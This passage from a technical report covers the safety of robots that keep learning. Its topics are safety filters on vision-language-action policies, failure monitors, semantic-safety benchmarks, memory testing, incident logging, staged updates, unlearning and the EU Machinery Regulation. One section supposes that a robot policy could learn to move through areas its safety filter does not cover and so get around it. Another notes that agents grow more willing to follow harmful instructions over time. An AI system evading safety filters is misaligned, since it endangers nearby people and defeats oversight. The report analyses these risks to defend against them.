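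Developers are also using learned models to stop robots. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's new reasoning model for robots halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume work once the area is clear. This is a useful extra layer of protection, but the model may not stop the robot if it misjudges the scene. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

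### Safety filters on VLAs

A barrier function needs the positions and shapes of objects, but a VLA takes in camera images. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, connected the two with a system called AEGIS:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the object most likely to be in the way.
2. A detector finds that object in the camera image, and depth measurements give its position in space.
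3. The software encloses the object in one ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and the gripper in another.
4. A barrier function keeps the two ellipsoids apart by changing the policy's commands when necessary.

The last step takes about a third of a millisecond, and the policy stays frozen. Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with π0.5 on 1,600 simulated episodes in which an obstacle stood near the target or in the arm's path.

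Agarwal built on AEGIS, which protects only the space around the gripper, so the forearm can still knock over a glass. Agarwal's filter places five ellipsoids along the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tracks an object if it moves. In simulation, both projects count a collision whenever the robot moves the object by more than a millimetre. On the real arm, Agarwal counted episodes in which the arm touched the object.

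| Test with π0.5 | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, fixed obstacles, all tasks | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| AEGIS, fixed obstacles, long tasks only | 83.5% | 40.2% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Agarwal's filter, simulated hazards, mostly moving | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Agarwal's filter, real arm | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

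The main result has some outside support. Agarwal ran the published AEGIS code on the same benchmark, using a different model to name the obstacles, and the arm collided in 30.8% of episodes, very close to the original figure.

A filter can raise task success by preventing collisions that interfere with the task, such as knocking over an obstacle that then hides or blocks the target. On the long tasks, however, AEGIS lowered success by eight percentage points. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high above the table. This is another case of distribution shift, caused here by the safety system, and the policy may behave erratically and fail to recover.

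Average success rates can hide this drawback. In tests with fixed obstacles, the arm avoided the obstacle but failed the task in 1.5% of episodes without a filter and 21.9% with one that covered the whole forearm. Overall success barely changed, because the filter also prevented failures that began with a collision.

In both sets of simulations, more than a quarter of episodes still ended in a collision. The proof by Hu and colleagues assumes that the system has chosen the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the gripper. They attribute most of the remaining collisions to perception errors, such as picking the wrong object or underestimating its size. In six of the 624 episodes in one of Agarwal's tests, the filter protected the wrong object because the vision-language model had given a plausible but incorrect name. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction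 in collisions as a measured result, not a guarantee.

Correcting commands one at a time also fits poorly with policies that plan commands in chunks. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes a filter that adjusts all the commands in a chunk together. In a demonstration on a real robot, the arm went around a bottle and finished its task.

### Training the policy to respect limits

Developers can also build safety into the weights. In safety-constrained training, the policy earns reward for completing tasks and incurs a cost for unsafe events. A common method maximizes:

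average reward − λ × average safety cost

The training program raises λ when the cost exceeds a chosen budget. The budget applies to an average, so a policy can stay within it and still occasionally hit something. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that this approach often leaves some violations or makes the policy too cautious.

ShieldVLA instead trains a second network to estimate which situations are still safe. Training rewards progress on the task when the robot is estimated to be safe, and recovery when it is near the edge of the safe region. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, the method cut the accumulated safety cost by 57% on average and raised the task success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA, an earlier method of this kind. The safety cost reflects both the number and severity of unsafe events, so it isn't directly comparable with the collision rates in the table.

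A robot that learns safety through practice may have to do unsafe things to find out that they are unsafe. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids some of this danger by letting the policy practise inside a learned video model that predicts progress and the risk of collision, but the policy learns to avoid only the collisions the video model can predict.

Retraining during deployment can also erase safe behavior trained into a policy's weights. A filter outside the policy avoids this problem, though it may have to correct the arm more often if retraining makes the policy less safe. The two approaches work well together, because a policy that already keeps the arm at a safe distance needs fewer corrections from the filter and spends less time in unfamiliar positions.

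### Detecting a failure while it happens

A runtime failure detector monitors an attempt and raises an alarm if it seems to be going wrong, so that the robot can stop or a person can take over. *SAFE* (2025) presents a small network that, like Backtrack's, turns a VLA's internal signals into a failure score. The network runs in less than a millisecond.

In simulation, a failed attempt received a higher score than a successful one about 82% of the time on tasks from the training data and about 78% of the time on new tasks. Guessing would give 50%. These percentages don't depend on what score the developers chose to trigger the alarm.

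SAFE sets its alarm threshold using the scores of recorded successful attempts, so that only a small share of them, α, would cross it. With α at 5%, about one successful attempt in 20 should cause a false alarm. This holds only if new attempts resemble the recorded ones, which is doubtful when a robot takes on new tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make SAFE more reliable under this kind of distribution shift. Choosing α involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed failures as choosing Backtrack's threshold.

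*OGAM* (2026) reports better detection in a narrower test. Its monitor tracks which objects a VLA's attention falls on and compares the pattern with that of successful runs. The test gave four policies reworded instructions that all four could carry out in their original wording. The monitor caught 87% to 100% of the failures, depending on the policy, and wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of the successes. The typical alarm came 5 to 12 seconds into a failing attempt.

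If a policy rarely fails, a large share of the monitor's stops can be unnecessary even when its false-alarm rate is low. One of the four policies, OpenVLA, failed 67 of 130 attempts. The monitor caught 58 of these failures and wrongly stopped three successes, so about 5% of its alarms were false. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version, failed 15 times. The monitor caught 13 of these failures and wrongly stopped five successes, so 28% of its alarms were false. The share of false alarms would also rise as a robot improves with experience, and people may start ignoring the alarms.

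Learning could also make a detector less accurate. SAFE interprets the internal signals of a particular model, and retraining changes how that model produces them. The policy stayed fixed in SAFECAST's experiments, so the results don't show how long a detector remains reliable on a robot whose weights change. Developers would probably need to test and recalibrate the detector after each update.

These detectors also look for failed tasks, so they can miss attempts that succeed unsafely.

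### Hazards that depend on meaning

A robot can obey every limit on speed, force and distance and still do something dangerous because of the objects involved, such as putting bleach on a shelf with food. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) gives the example of pointing a knife at a person. Google's researchers call avoiding such hazards semantic safety, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes it as a layer of reasoning above low-level systems such as collision avoidance.

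A filter can enforce some of these rules once engineers express them as geometry. For the knife, h could be the angle between the blade and the direction to the nearest person, minus 30 degrees. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites earlier work by Brunke and colleagues that applies barrier functions to semantic constraints. But a camera system has to recognize the knife and the person, and nobody can write a rule in advance for every dangerous combination of objects in a home.

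Google DeepMind tests semantic safety with a series of benchmarks named ASIMOV. The first appeared in March 2025 with *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which also tried giving models written rules of conduct. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, followed in September with ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts:

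- 319 written scenarios based on hospital injury reports test whether a model recognizes a risk and understands how an action would change it.
- 287 generated videos test whether it sees an injury coming and knows the last moment at which a robot could prevent it.
- 164 images, each paired with a robot's physical limits, test whether it respects those limits. For example, a model has to point to the objects that a robot can lift if each arm can carry 10 kilograms.

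The best models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the type of risk in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging actions, with top scores of 74% for how an action would affect the risk and 66% for how severe the remaining risk would be. Accuracy at recognizing risks was also lower on video than on text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

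The models did worst on physical limits. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of answers broke the stated constraint, for instance by pointing to something the robot couldn't safely hold. Smaller and faster models, the kind a robot could run on its own hardware, generally scored lower across the benchmark. Jindal and colleagues found that more reasoning time and extra training on physical constraints both helped. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores reflect the models of late 2025 rather than the best current ones.

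The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, was released on July 30, 2026. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it tests whether a reasoning model that directs a VLA refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The announcement includes no scores for this benchmark. Hansen and Xu report Google's own results for two other tests, one on following safety instructions and one on noticing people nearby, in which Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 did better than its predecessor and other leading models.

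A good score would still leave much unknown about a particular robot. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, argues that ASIMOV-Agentic checks a model's behaviour under test conditions but doesn't certify the whole system or settle what a robot may do at a given site. ASIMOV-2.0's questions also don't include a long history of stored tasks. Software agents became more willing to carry out harmful instructions after gathering ordinary experience, so a model that recognizes the danger of bleach on its first day may need retesting months later.

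Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, which together stop hazards that would pass through any one of them. This works best when the safeguards fail for different reasons. If the same vision-language model judges whether a task is safe and selects which object the filter should avoid, misidentifying one bottle can make both safeguards fail.

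### When the filter's corrections look like failures

A learning robot may mistake a delay caused by the filter for a fault in its own plan. Suppose the policy requests 1.0 metres per second, the filter allows only 0.6 because someone is standing nearby, and the task runs out of time. If the software stores only the images, the request and the outcome, the record won't show that the filter slowed the robot. The robot may then learn to abandon a plan that would have worked if nobody had been nearby.

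A robot might learn something good, such as taking a route further from people, where the filter doesn't slow it down. But it might also find routes that the filter doesn't cover. Agarwal's filter has no ellipsoids on the elbow or upper arm, so it restricts a movement that brings the elbow close to an obstacle less than one that brings the gripper close. A training method that rewards speed, as RECAP's value function does, could favour such movements without anyone intending it.

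Successful attempts can mislead too. If the filter slows a movement from 1.0 to 0.6 metres per second and the software stores the requested speed with the success, the robot may later retrieve the faster movement as proven. The mistake would stay hidden until someone loosened the filter or copied the record to a robot with weaker limits.

Filters sometimes make a task fail. In one example from *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, a filter that kept a robot from spilling a bag's contents also stopped it from lifting the bag. Agarwal notes that the policy doesn't observe the filter's corrections within its current action chunk, which can make it harder for the policy to recover when it needs a new plan.

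Hu and colleagues and Agarwal both used frozen policies, which can't learn from blocked attempts, so these experiments don't test whether a robot would learn to get around a filter. That risk is a reasonable inference from how the learning methods work, but its size is unknown.

Agarwal proposes feeding the corrections back to the policy. A robot's software could likewise record each time the filter intervenes, along with the command the arm carried out. Training could then treat a blocked command as a sign that the request was unsafe, and a retrieved note could include an instruction to wait for the person to move. This makes the robot less likely to learn the wrong lesson, but it also gives the learning system detailed information about where the filter does and doesn't intervene.

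## Inspecting, testing and reversing what a robot has learned

A safety filter can stop a robot from squeezing a glass too hard, but the lesson that made it try stays in its memory. To correct that lesson, a person has to find it, check that it caused the behaviour, and remove it without damaging the other things the robot has learned. The difficulty depends on how the robot stores its experience.

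### What a person can inspect

*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory in software agents, distinguishes explicit experience, which people can read and edit, from implicit experience, which is stored in a model's parameters. Robots also store images and vectors, which fall somewhere between the two.

| Form of memory | What a person can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Written notes (MEM, PhysMem) | The text and every change to it | Whether the policy uses the text, and what the text leaves out |
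| Stored images (MemER) | The scene as the camera recorded it | Which details in the image affect the policy |
| Stored vectors (MemoryVLA, Retrieve-then-Steer) | When the software added or retrieved an entry | What the numbers represent |
| Changed weights (RECAP, FERT) | Which numbers changed, and by how much | What the robot will now do differently |

Developers can make stored vectors easier to inspect by linking each one to the image it came from. A person can then look at that image, although the vector may not preserve every detail in it.

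Changed weights have no such link. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) describes an edit that corrected a policy's misreading of one instruction. The edit changed about 450 million stored values, or 13.4% of the total, and the robot then succeeded in 55 of 64 test episodes. Another edit changed only 8,056 values and fixed nothing, but it made the gripper close in the first action chunk in 94% of episodes, compared with 2% for the large edit. The number of changed values is therefore a poor guide to how much the behaviour will change.

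In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied a fault they call state hallucination, in which a robot acts as if it had achieved something it hasn't. For example, it closes its gripper on empty air, then moves as if it were carrying and placing an object. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the policy's internal signals down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were much more active in episodes with this fault than in other failures or in successes.

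An inspector can monitor these specific features. But the researchers needed labelled examples of the fault to find the features, so the method works better for tracing a known problem than for listing everything a retrained policy has learned.

### Why a readable note is not yet an explanation

A note can be accurate and match what the robot does without influencing the robot's behavior. Suppose a note records that a cup is in the left cupboard, and the robot opens the left cupboard. The robot may have used the note, or it may always start with the left cupboard.

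In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call a model's written reasoning functional if it improves performance, and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action. They studied driving models, but the distinction also applies to a robot's notes. Reasoning must match the action to be faithful, but a match isn't proof, because a model can choose its action in some other way and still produce matching text.

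The direct way to test whether a robot relies on a note is to edit the note. If someone changes "left" to "right" and nothing else, a robot that relies on the note should open the right-hand cupboard. Foutter and colleagues give the example of changing a driving model's stated manoeuvre from keeping its lane to turning right. If the text is faithful, the car's planned path must then turn right.

Software agents often do badly on tests of this kind. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the memories of agents built on four published designs. The agents usually did much worse at their tasks when the researchers removed or replaced detailed records of past attempts. Corrupting the short written lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant text or strings of symbols, usually made little difference.

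One of the designs, ReasoningBank, stored only short lessons. Removing them lowered performance on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with meaningless symbols had little effect. The agents apparently benefited from having text in the input, largely regardless of its content. The tests measured task performance, so they could have missed cases where an agent acted differently but did equally well. They included a simulated household but no physical robots.

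*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger effect in a simulated robot whose policy writes a short passage of reasoning before each action chunk. The researchers gave the policy an instruction that named the wrong object, but supplied the reasoning it would have written for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate but left it 38.0 points below normal, so the text strongly influenced the robot's actions but did not fully determine them. The policy rewrites its reasoning for every chunk, so the experiment doesn't test a memory that lasts for minutes.

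### Testing whether memory leads to the right action

Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, tested robot memory more directly. In one simulated task, the robot had to return a block to the tray it came from. They created pairs of histories that ended with identical images, joint positions and instructions but differed in which tray the block had come from. They gave the policy each memory in turn, with the same random noise.

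Swapping the memory changed the robot's movement in all 64 pairs, but the robot moved towards the correct tray only 73% of the time. It chose correctly with both memories and all three noise settings in only 20 of the 64 pairs. The same policy had completed the ordinary version of the task in all 20 attempts. In a later step of another task, swapping the memory changed the movement in all 24 pairs but never changed which tray the robot chose.

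To pass the test, the robot's behaviour must therefore change in the way the memory predicts, not just change. The method also works for memories that nobody can read, such as the stored vectors that Zhang and colleagues swapped. It can also reveal specific weaknesses. At one of the four tray positions, the robot chose correctly only 11.5% of the time, compared with at least 86.5% at the others.

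A developer could test MEM-style notes as follows:

1. Save a moment from a task, including the images, joint positions, instruction, note and random seed.
2. Choose a fact that the cameras can't currently show, such as whether the robot has already fetched the butter.
3. Delete that fact from the note and write down the expected result, which is that the robot goes to fetch butter.
4. Run the policy with the original note, the edited note, and a reworded note with the same meaning.
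5. Repeat with other random seeds and other facts, and count how often the behaviour matches the prediction.

The reworded note should leave the behaviour unchanged. If it doesn't, the policy may be reacting to the wording instead of the meaning.

MEM's design makes a failed test easier to diagnose, because a note can affect the arm only through the next subtask. The developer can check whether the edited note changes the subtask, and then whether the arm carries out the new subtask. A robot could pass the first check but fail the second if the result of its movements doesn't match its written plan, a mismatch that *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap".

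Torne and colleagues report that MEM scored lower without its notes, which suggests that the notes are useful. But the ReasoningBank result shows why removing text is no substitute for editing it.

### Why MEM's notes can't serve as an incident record

MEM leaves failed attempts out of its notes to reduce distribution shift. Suppose a robot pulls three times at a stuck cupboard door, then pulls harder and breaks the hinge. Its note might record only that it opened the cupboard, so someone reading the notes later would not learn about the failed pulls.

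*Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes its model's notes, which can include failed grasps, as an interpretable log. But the log contains only what the model detected. If the model wrongly infers that the gripper is holding a block, the log will contain that error.

A separate log that the policy never reads can record every failure for investigators without causing distribution shift. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives another reason to keep original records separate from summaries. In its tests, software agents that could choose whether to keep, delete or combine records did better than agents forced to combine them.

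To let an investigator reconstruct a decision, the log should hold:

- **Sensor data:** camera images, joint positions and force readings, with accurate times.
- **Commands:** what the policy requested, what the safety filter changed, and what the arm actually did.
- **Memory:** the notes before and after each update, and every entry the software retrieved, with its source.
- **Versions:** identifiers for the weights, experience store, software and filter settings, together with the random seed for each chunk.
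- **Human interventions:** instructions, emergency stops, takeovers, success labels and edits to the memory.

Without knowing the random seed, an investigator might blame a stored lesson for a difference caused by noise. On a real two-armed robot, Zhang and colleagues found that changing the seed altered the commanded joint positions almost nine times as much as swapping the memory. Using the seed, they could reproduce the robot's saved commands exactly on a computer, but repeating the same starting sequence on the real robot didn't reliably produce the same direction of movement.

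Storage is a problem mainly for video. Commands for 14 joints, sent 50 times a second at four bytes each, take up about 10 megabytes an hour. Four cameras, each recording at one megabit per second, together produce about 1.8 gigabytes an hour. A robot could keep its commands and version records for a long time, but keep video long term only from around events such as a takeover or a blocked command. This would miss damage that nobody noticed at the time, so the robot should also keep all its video for at least a few days, subject to privacy law. The learning software should have no permission to change the log.

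### What a test result covers

A test result applies to one memory snapshot, a saved copy of the weights, stored experience and software version that together determine the robot's behaviour at a given moment. For example, the PhysMem robot tested by Li and colleagues stacked new stones in 4 of 10 trials without earlier lessons and in 8 of 10 with them. The planner and controller were the same both times, so a buyer who knew only the robot's name and software version could not tell which result to expect.

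Some parts of a snapshot may be outside the developer's control. If Google stopped offering the model that PhysMem uses as its planner, the developers could restore every stored lesson and still not get the same behaviour.

If a robot updates its memory after each of ten trials, the trials test up to ten different versions of it. To test one version ten times, the developers have to restore the same memory snapshot before each trial.

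Even then, ten trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If a robot succeeds in a fraction p of n trials, a standard 95% interval for its true success rate, called the Wilson interval, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 8 successes in 10 trials, the interval for the success rate is about 49% to 94%, so the robot might fail half the time or only once in 17 attempts. For 4 successes in 10, the interval is about 17% to 69%. Individual MEM results also come from ten trials and have similarly wide intervals.

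Detecting rare accidents takes far more trials. If each trial has a probability q of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in 300 trials is (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when q is 1%. So 300 trials without harm show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. At that rate, a robot that does 20 jobs a day would cause harm about once every five days.

Showing that harmful events occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials would take about 30,000 trials without one. At four minutes per trial, roughly the pace of FERT's robots, that is 2,000 hours of robot time, or about 21 hours for a fleet of 96. A company could do this before a major release, but not before every update if new weights reach its robots within seconds, as they do in AgiBot's SOP system.

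Both calculations describe the version tested and assume the trials are independent and resemble ordinary use. If the robot then learns something new, the old results still provide some evidence about it, but how much depends on how far the lesson affects its behaviour. A change to the weights could affect any task, whereas a note about one drawer may affect very little.

### Approving changes in stages

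A manufacturer can handle this by treating each batch of lessons as a new release. The groups named below practise or propose parts of the following procedure, though none of them describes all of it for household robots:

1. **Limit what a robot may learn by itself.** In PhysMem, developed at Stanford and UC San Diego, lessons can change the planner's decisions but not the controller that moves the arm. A household robot could similarly learn where the cups are without being able to raise its own force limits.
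2. **Quarantine new lessons.** PhysMem holds its hypotheses in a separate tier until they have enough support. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes estimating how each memory affects a software agent's answer, then using only those that reliably improve it.
3. **Run a fixed regression test.** This is a set of old tasks that the developers repeat after every change to check for lost abilities. Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, recommend testing both the abilities a robot should keep and its performance on safety-critical tasks. They work at Florida International University and study how to remove unwanted behaviour from VLAs.
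4. **Try the change on a few robots.** Software developers call this a canary deployment, and Ranjan and Polyzou designed their updates to be compatible with it.
5. **Release it more widely in steps.** Ranjan and Polyzou also propose staged evaluation. At each step, the manufacturer can compare the rates of human takeovers, blocked commands and failures with those of the previous version.
6. **Keep a rollback ready.** Ranjan and Polyzou put their changes in small sets of added weights, which an operator can remove to return to the earlier model.

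PhysMem's planner also reads hypotheses that are still being tested. A stricter quarantine would limit their use to simulation or supervised trials, but the robot would learn more slowly because it would collect less evidence for each hypothesis during ordinary work.

A regression test also has to be large enough to detect a meaningful loss. An update that lowers the success rate on a task from 95% to 90% doubles the number of failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level, developers need about 430 trials of each version. Starting both versions from the same set of simulated situations can reduce this number, because differences between situations then have less effect on the comparison.

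A change can raise a robot's average success rate while making it worse at some tasks. When Lee and colleagues changed a policy to reduce state hallucination, the average success rate rose by 22 percentage points, but the new version kept only 89% of the behaviours that had been satisfactory before. Developers should therefore compare the two versions case by case and look closely at tasks that used to work.

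The trial on a few robots can catch problems that a laboratory test misses, such as a conflict between new weights and the notes already stored in a particular home. Ten robots doing 20 jobs a day would complete 1,400 jobs in a week. If none caused harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful jobs would be about 0.2%, which is useful evidence but too weak to rule out rare serious accidents.

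SOP updates robots almost immediately, skipping these stages. That suits a supervised site where people can step in, but leaves little time to find a fault before it reaches every robot. This would be hard to justify in private homes.

### Deleting a lesson or restoring a snapshot

Deleting a stored lesson is the simplest reversal, provided someone has identified the right one. The software should also delete or recheck any lessons derived from it, and keep the original records so that people can review the decision. PhysMem makes that review harder because it removes the supporting records from its memory when it promotes a hypothesis to a principle. If someone later doubts the principle, the evidence may be gone unless a separate log has a copy.

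Restoring a snapshot works even when nobody knows which lesson is at fault. Zhang and colleagues tested a small version of this by erasing a simulated robot's memory during a task. Without restoration, the robot completed 6 of 36 episodes. It completed 20 when the researchers restored one important 4,096-byte part of the memory, the same number as when they rebuilt the entire memory. With no fault, it completed 26. The robot executed 30 or 90 commands before its memory came back, and restoring a memory doesn't undo those movements.

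An old snapshot can also contain outdated information. A robot restored on Friday to its memory from Monday may look for cups where they were on Monday. Storing skills separately from facts about the home would let an operator reverse a bad skill without losing the current locations of objects.

### Removing a lesson from the weights

A lesson stored in a model's weights can't be removed by deleting a single entry. Retraining an earlier copy of the model without the bad recording removes that recording's direct influence, but requires a full training run. Machine unlearning is meant to avoid that work by adjusting the finished model to remove selected knowledge and keep the rest.

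Gradient ascent is a simple method that reverses ordinary training by increasing the model's error on unwanted examples. Lee and colleagues compared it with their own method, SOUL, which reduces the activity of features linked to state hallucination and strengthens those linked to success.

| Simulated test | Measure | Original policy | Gradient ascent | SOUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Task success | 26.0% | 0.0% | 58.0% |
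| OpenVLA | Episodes with state hallucination | 70.0% | 84.0% | 44.0% |
| π0.5 | Task success | 41.9% | 4.8% | 54.3% |
| π0.5 | Episodes with state hallucination | 40.0% | 60.0% | 22.9% |

Gradient ascent nearly destroyed both policies and made the original fault more common. SOUL did much better. In 50 trials on a real robot arm, it raised the rate of success without hallucination by an average of 20 percentage points. But the fault remained common in simulation, and the researchers tested only pick-and-place tasks.

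Ranjan and Polyzou's method, VLA-Forget, changes three parts of a VLA to remove unwanted behaviour: the part that processes images, the part that connects images to language, and the part that produces actions. In one test, unsafe or disallowed behaviour occurred in 5% of cases when they changed all three parts, and in 8% to 15% when they changed only one. Unwanted behaviour can therefore be spread across the model, and correcting only one part may leave some of it behind.

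Compressing a model can bring back some of the unsafe behaviour it had unlearned. Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it runs faster on a robot. After strong rounding, the rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 5% to 8% with VLA-Forget and from 5% to 16% with gradient ascent, so testing the full model doesn't show that the compressed version is safe.

These methods also don't prove that the model has forgotten the data behind a behaviour. Ranjan and Polyzou state that VLA-Forget offers no formal guarantee of erasure, and they leave open whether it removes knowledge or only suppresses its effects. This matters if a family wants a company to remove all influence of video from their home, or if a false recording has taught the robot several bad habits and the developers have found only one. Repeated unlearning may also gradually damage the model. For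 now, retraining without the recording is safer when removal must be complete. Developers should treat an unlearned model as a new version that needs the full set of tests.

### Whether to freeze the memory

A manufacturer could avoid many of these problems by freezing the weights and the experience store after testing. The robot could still use short-term memory within a task, as MEM does, but it would start every task from the same snapshot. Its test results would remain valid as long as its surroundings resembled the test conditions.

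A robot whose lessons are frozen would keep repeating mistakes. Across PhysMem's three tests with new objects, the robot succeeded in 12 of 30 trials with its earlier lessons frozen and in 17 of 30 when it could continue learning. Most of the difference came from the new balls. A gap of this size would occur by chance about one time in five, so the benefit is plausible but uncertain.

The harm from repeated mistakes also depends on the size of the fleet. If 1,000 robots each fail to open a certain type of drawer once a day, and the next release is a month away, they will fail about 30,000 times before it arrives. This may be acceptable if each failure wastes a minute, but not if each one scratches the drawer.

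A reasonable compromise is to freeze the weights and any lessons about force or speed between releases, while letting robots update facts such as where objects are. Manufacturers could also let robots adopt some cautious lessons immediately, such as avoiding a damaged drawer, but require approval for lessons that allow more force. Even cautious lessons need limits, because a robot that learns to avoid the stove after a minor burn to its gripper might leave a pan on the heat.

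## Legal rules for machines that change after sale

Product-safety law usually judges a machine as it is when the manufacturer sells it. The manufacturer assesses the risks, checks the design against the rules and declares that the machine complies. A robot that learns can behave differently a month later, even if nobody has repaired it or installed an update. Lawmakers therefore have to decide how far the original declaration covers behaviour the robot learns after sale, and who is responsible when that behaviour injures someone.

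### The European Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, directly addresses machines that change after sale. It applies from January 20, 2027, and replaces a 2006 directive. Its preamble, also in the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), notes that newer machines can learn new actions and become more autonomous.

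Before selling a machine, the manufacturer has to assess its risks, including any it can foresee from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. The assessment also has to cover software updates that the manufacturer already plans. For example, a company that expects its robot to learn how hard to grip a family's cups has to consider what happens if the robot learns to grip too hard. Such an assessment works less well for a robot that writes its own rules, as PhysMem does, because the manufacturer can't list those rules in advance.

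The regulation describes machines that learn as having "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", but it doesn't define the term. The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or could also include the far more common systems that learn in training and then stay fixed.

The preamble gives some support to the narrower reading. In it, the European Union states that the rules on outside assessment of safety software should not apply to software "incapable of learning or evolving", and a frozen model can no longer learn. But the same sentence describes the exempt software as programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, which is an odd way to describe a neural network.

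An official guide should eventually help, though it won't be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission's expert group endorsed four draft chapters on November 5, 2026, but the drafters had not yet agreed on the text about AI in safety functions.

The wording also leaves MEM's status unclear. A robot using MEM changes its behaviour during a task but starts each task from the same state. An experience store is more likely to be covered, because its effects last for weeks. The regulation refers to a machine's behaviour and logic, not its weights, so a manufacturer probably couldn't avoid the rules by arguing that the weights are frozen. A fleet that retrains on its own experience, like AgiBot's, fits the phrase on either reading.

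### Which parts need an outside assessor

Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but some categories need a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has authorized to assess products. The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the Machinery Expert Group, which advises the Commission, confirm that using a notified body is obligatory for everything in Part A of the regulation's Annex I. Part A includes safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

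A safety function serves to remove or reduce a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. Stopping the arm when a child comes near is a safety function, while washing a plate is not. The need for outside assessment therefore depends on what the learned part is for:

| Part of the robot | Does it need outside assessment as a learned safety function? |
|---|---|
| A task policy with memory, behind a separate safety filter | Probably not, because its purpose is to do the job |
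| A fixed program that limits speed or applies the brakes | No, because it can't learn |
| A person detector that triggers a stop and keeps learning in use | Yes |
| The same detector with its weights frozen before sale | Unclear, because the regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour |
| A learning task policy that the manufacturer relies on to keep the arm away from people | Probably yes, because it also does the work of a safety filter |

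The fixed program may still belong to another category, logic units for safety functions. Manufacturers can assess those themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. (Harmonised standards are technical standards that the EU recognizes as a way to meet its rules.)

When a machine has a learned safety system built in, the outside assessment covers only that system. A manufacturer can therefore avoid the assessment by putting a simple, fixed filter between the policy and the motors. This is often good engineering, but then no outsider has to examine the part of the robot that learns most. If the filter limits force but can't recognize bleach, where the robot puts the bleach depends on a policy that only the manufacturer has assessed.

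Some procedures also suit learning systems better than others. In a type-examination, the notified body examines a design, and the manufacturer then makes products that match it. A detector that keeps learning may soon stop matching the examined design. In full quality assurance, the notified body examines how the manufacturer designs, makes and tests its products, which may suit a learning system better if the manufacturer releases lessons in controlled batches.

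### Limits on learning and the required records

A task policy that needs no outside assessment still has to meet the European Union's design requirements in Annex III. Manufacturers must prevent changes to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning. A robot that raises its grip force after each failed attempt at a jar would break this rule if the force could hurt someone.

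Machines with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space and be correctable at all times. The task and space are fairly clear for a welding robot, but a manufacturer of a home robot might define the task as household chores and the space as the whole home, which would rule out very little.

Where relevant, such a machine must also be able to tell its operator what it will do and why. A robot running MEM could display its next subtask. Giving the reason is harder, because a model's written explanation may not match the process that produced the action.

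The regulation requires three kinds of record:

- **Software versions:** a log of safety software that anyone uploads after sale, and of related interventions, available for five years after each upload.
- **Safety decisions:** data on how software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines reached their decisions, which the machine's operator or manufacturer must be able to keep for one year.
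- **Software changes:** evidence of any intervention in the installed software or change to its configuration, with no stated retention period.

These records could leave out the cause of an accident. Suppose a robot retrieves a bad lesson, squeezes a glass too hard and cuts someone's hand. The record of safety decisions may show that the filter allowed the command, but the rule doesn't clearly require the robot to record which lesson the policy retrieved. It is also unclear whether a new note in an experience store counts as a change to the software's configuration. A fuller technical log would show which lesson was retrieved, but the manufacturer would have to choose to keep one.

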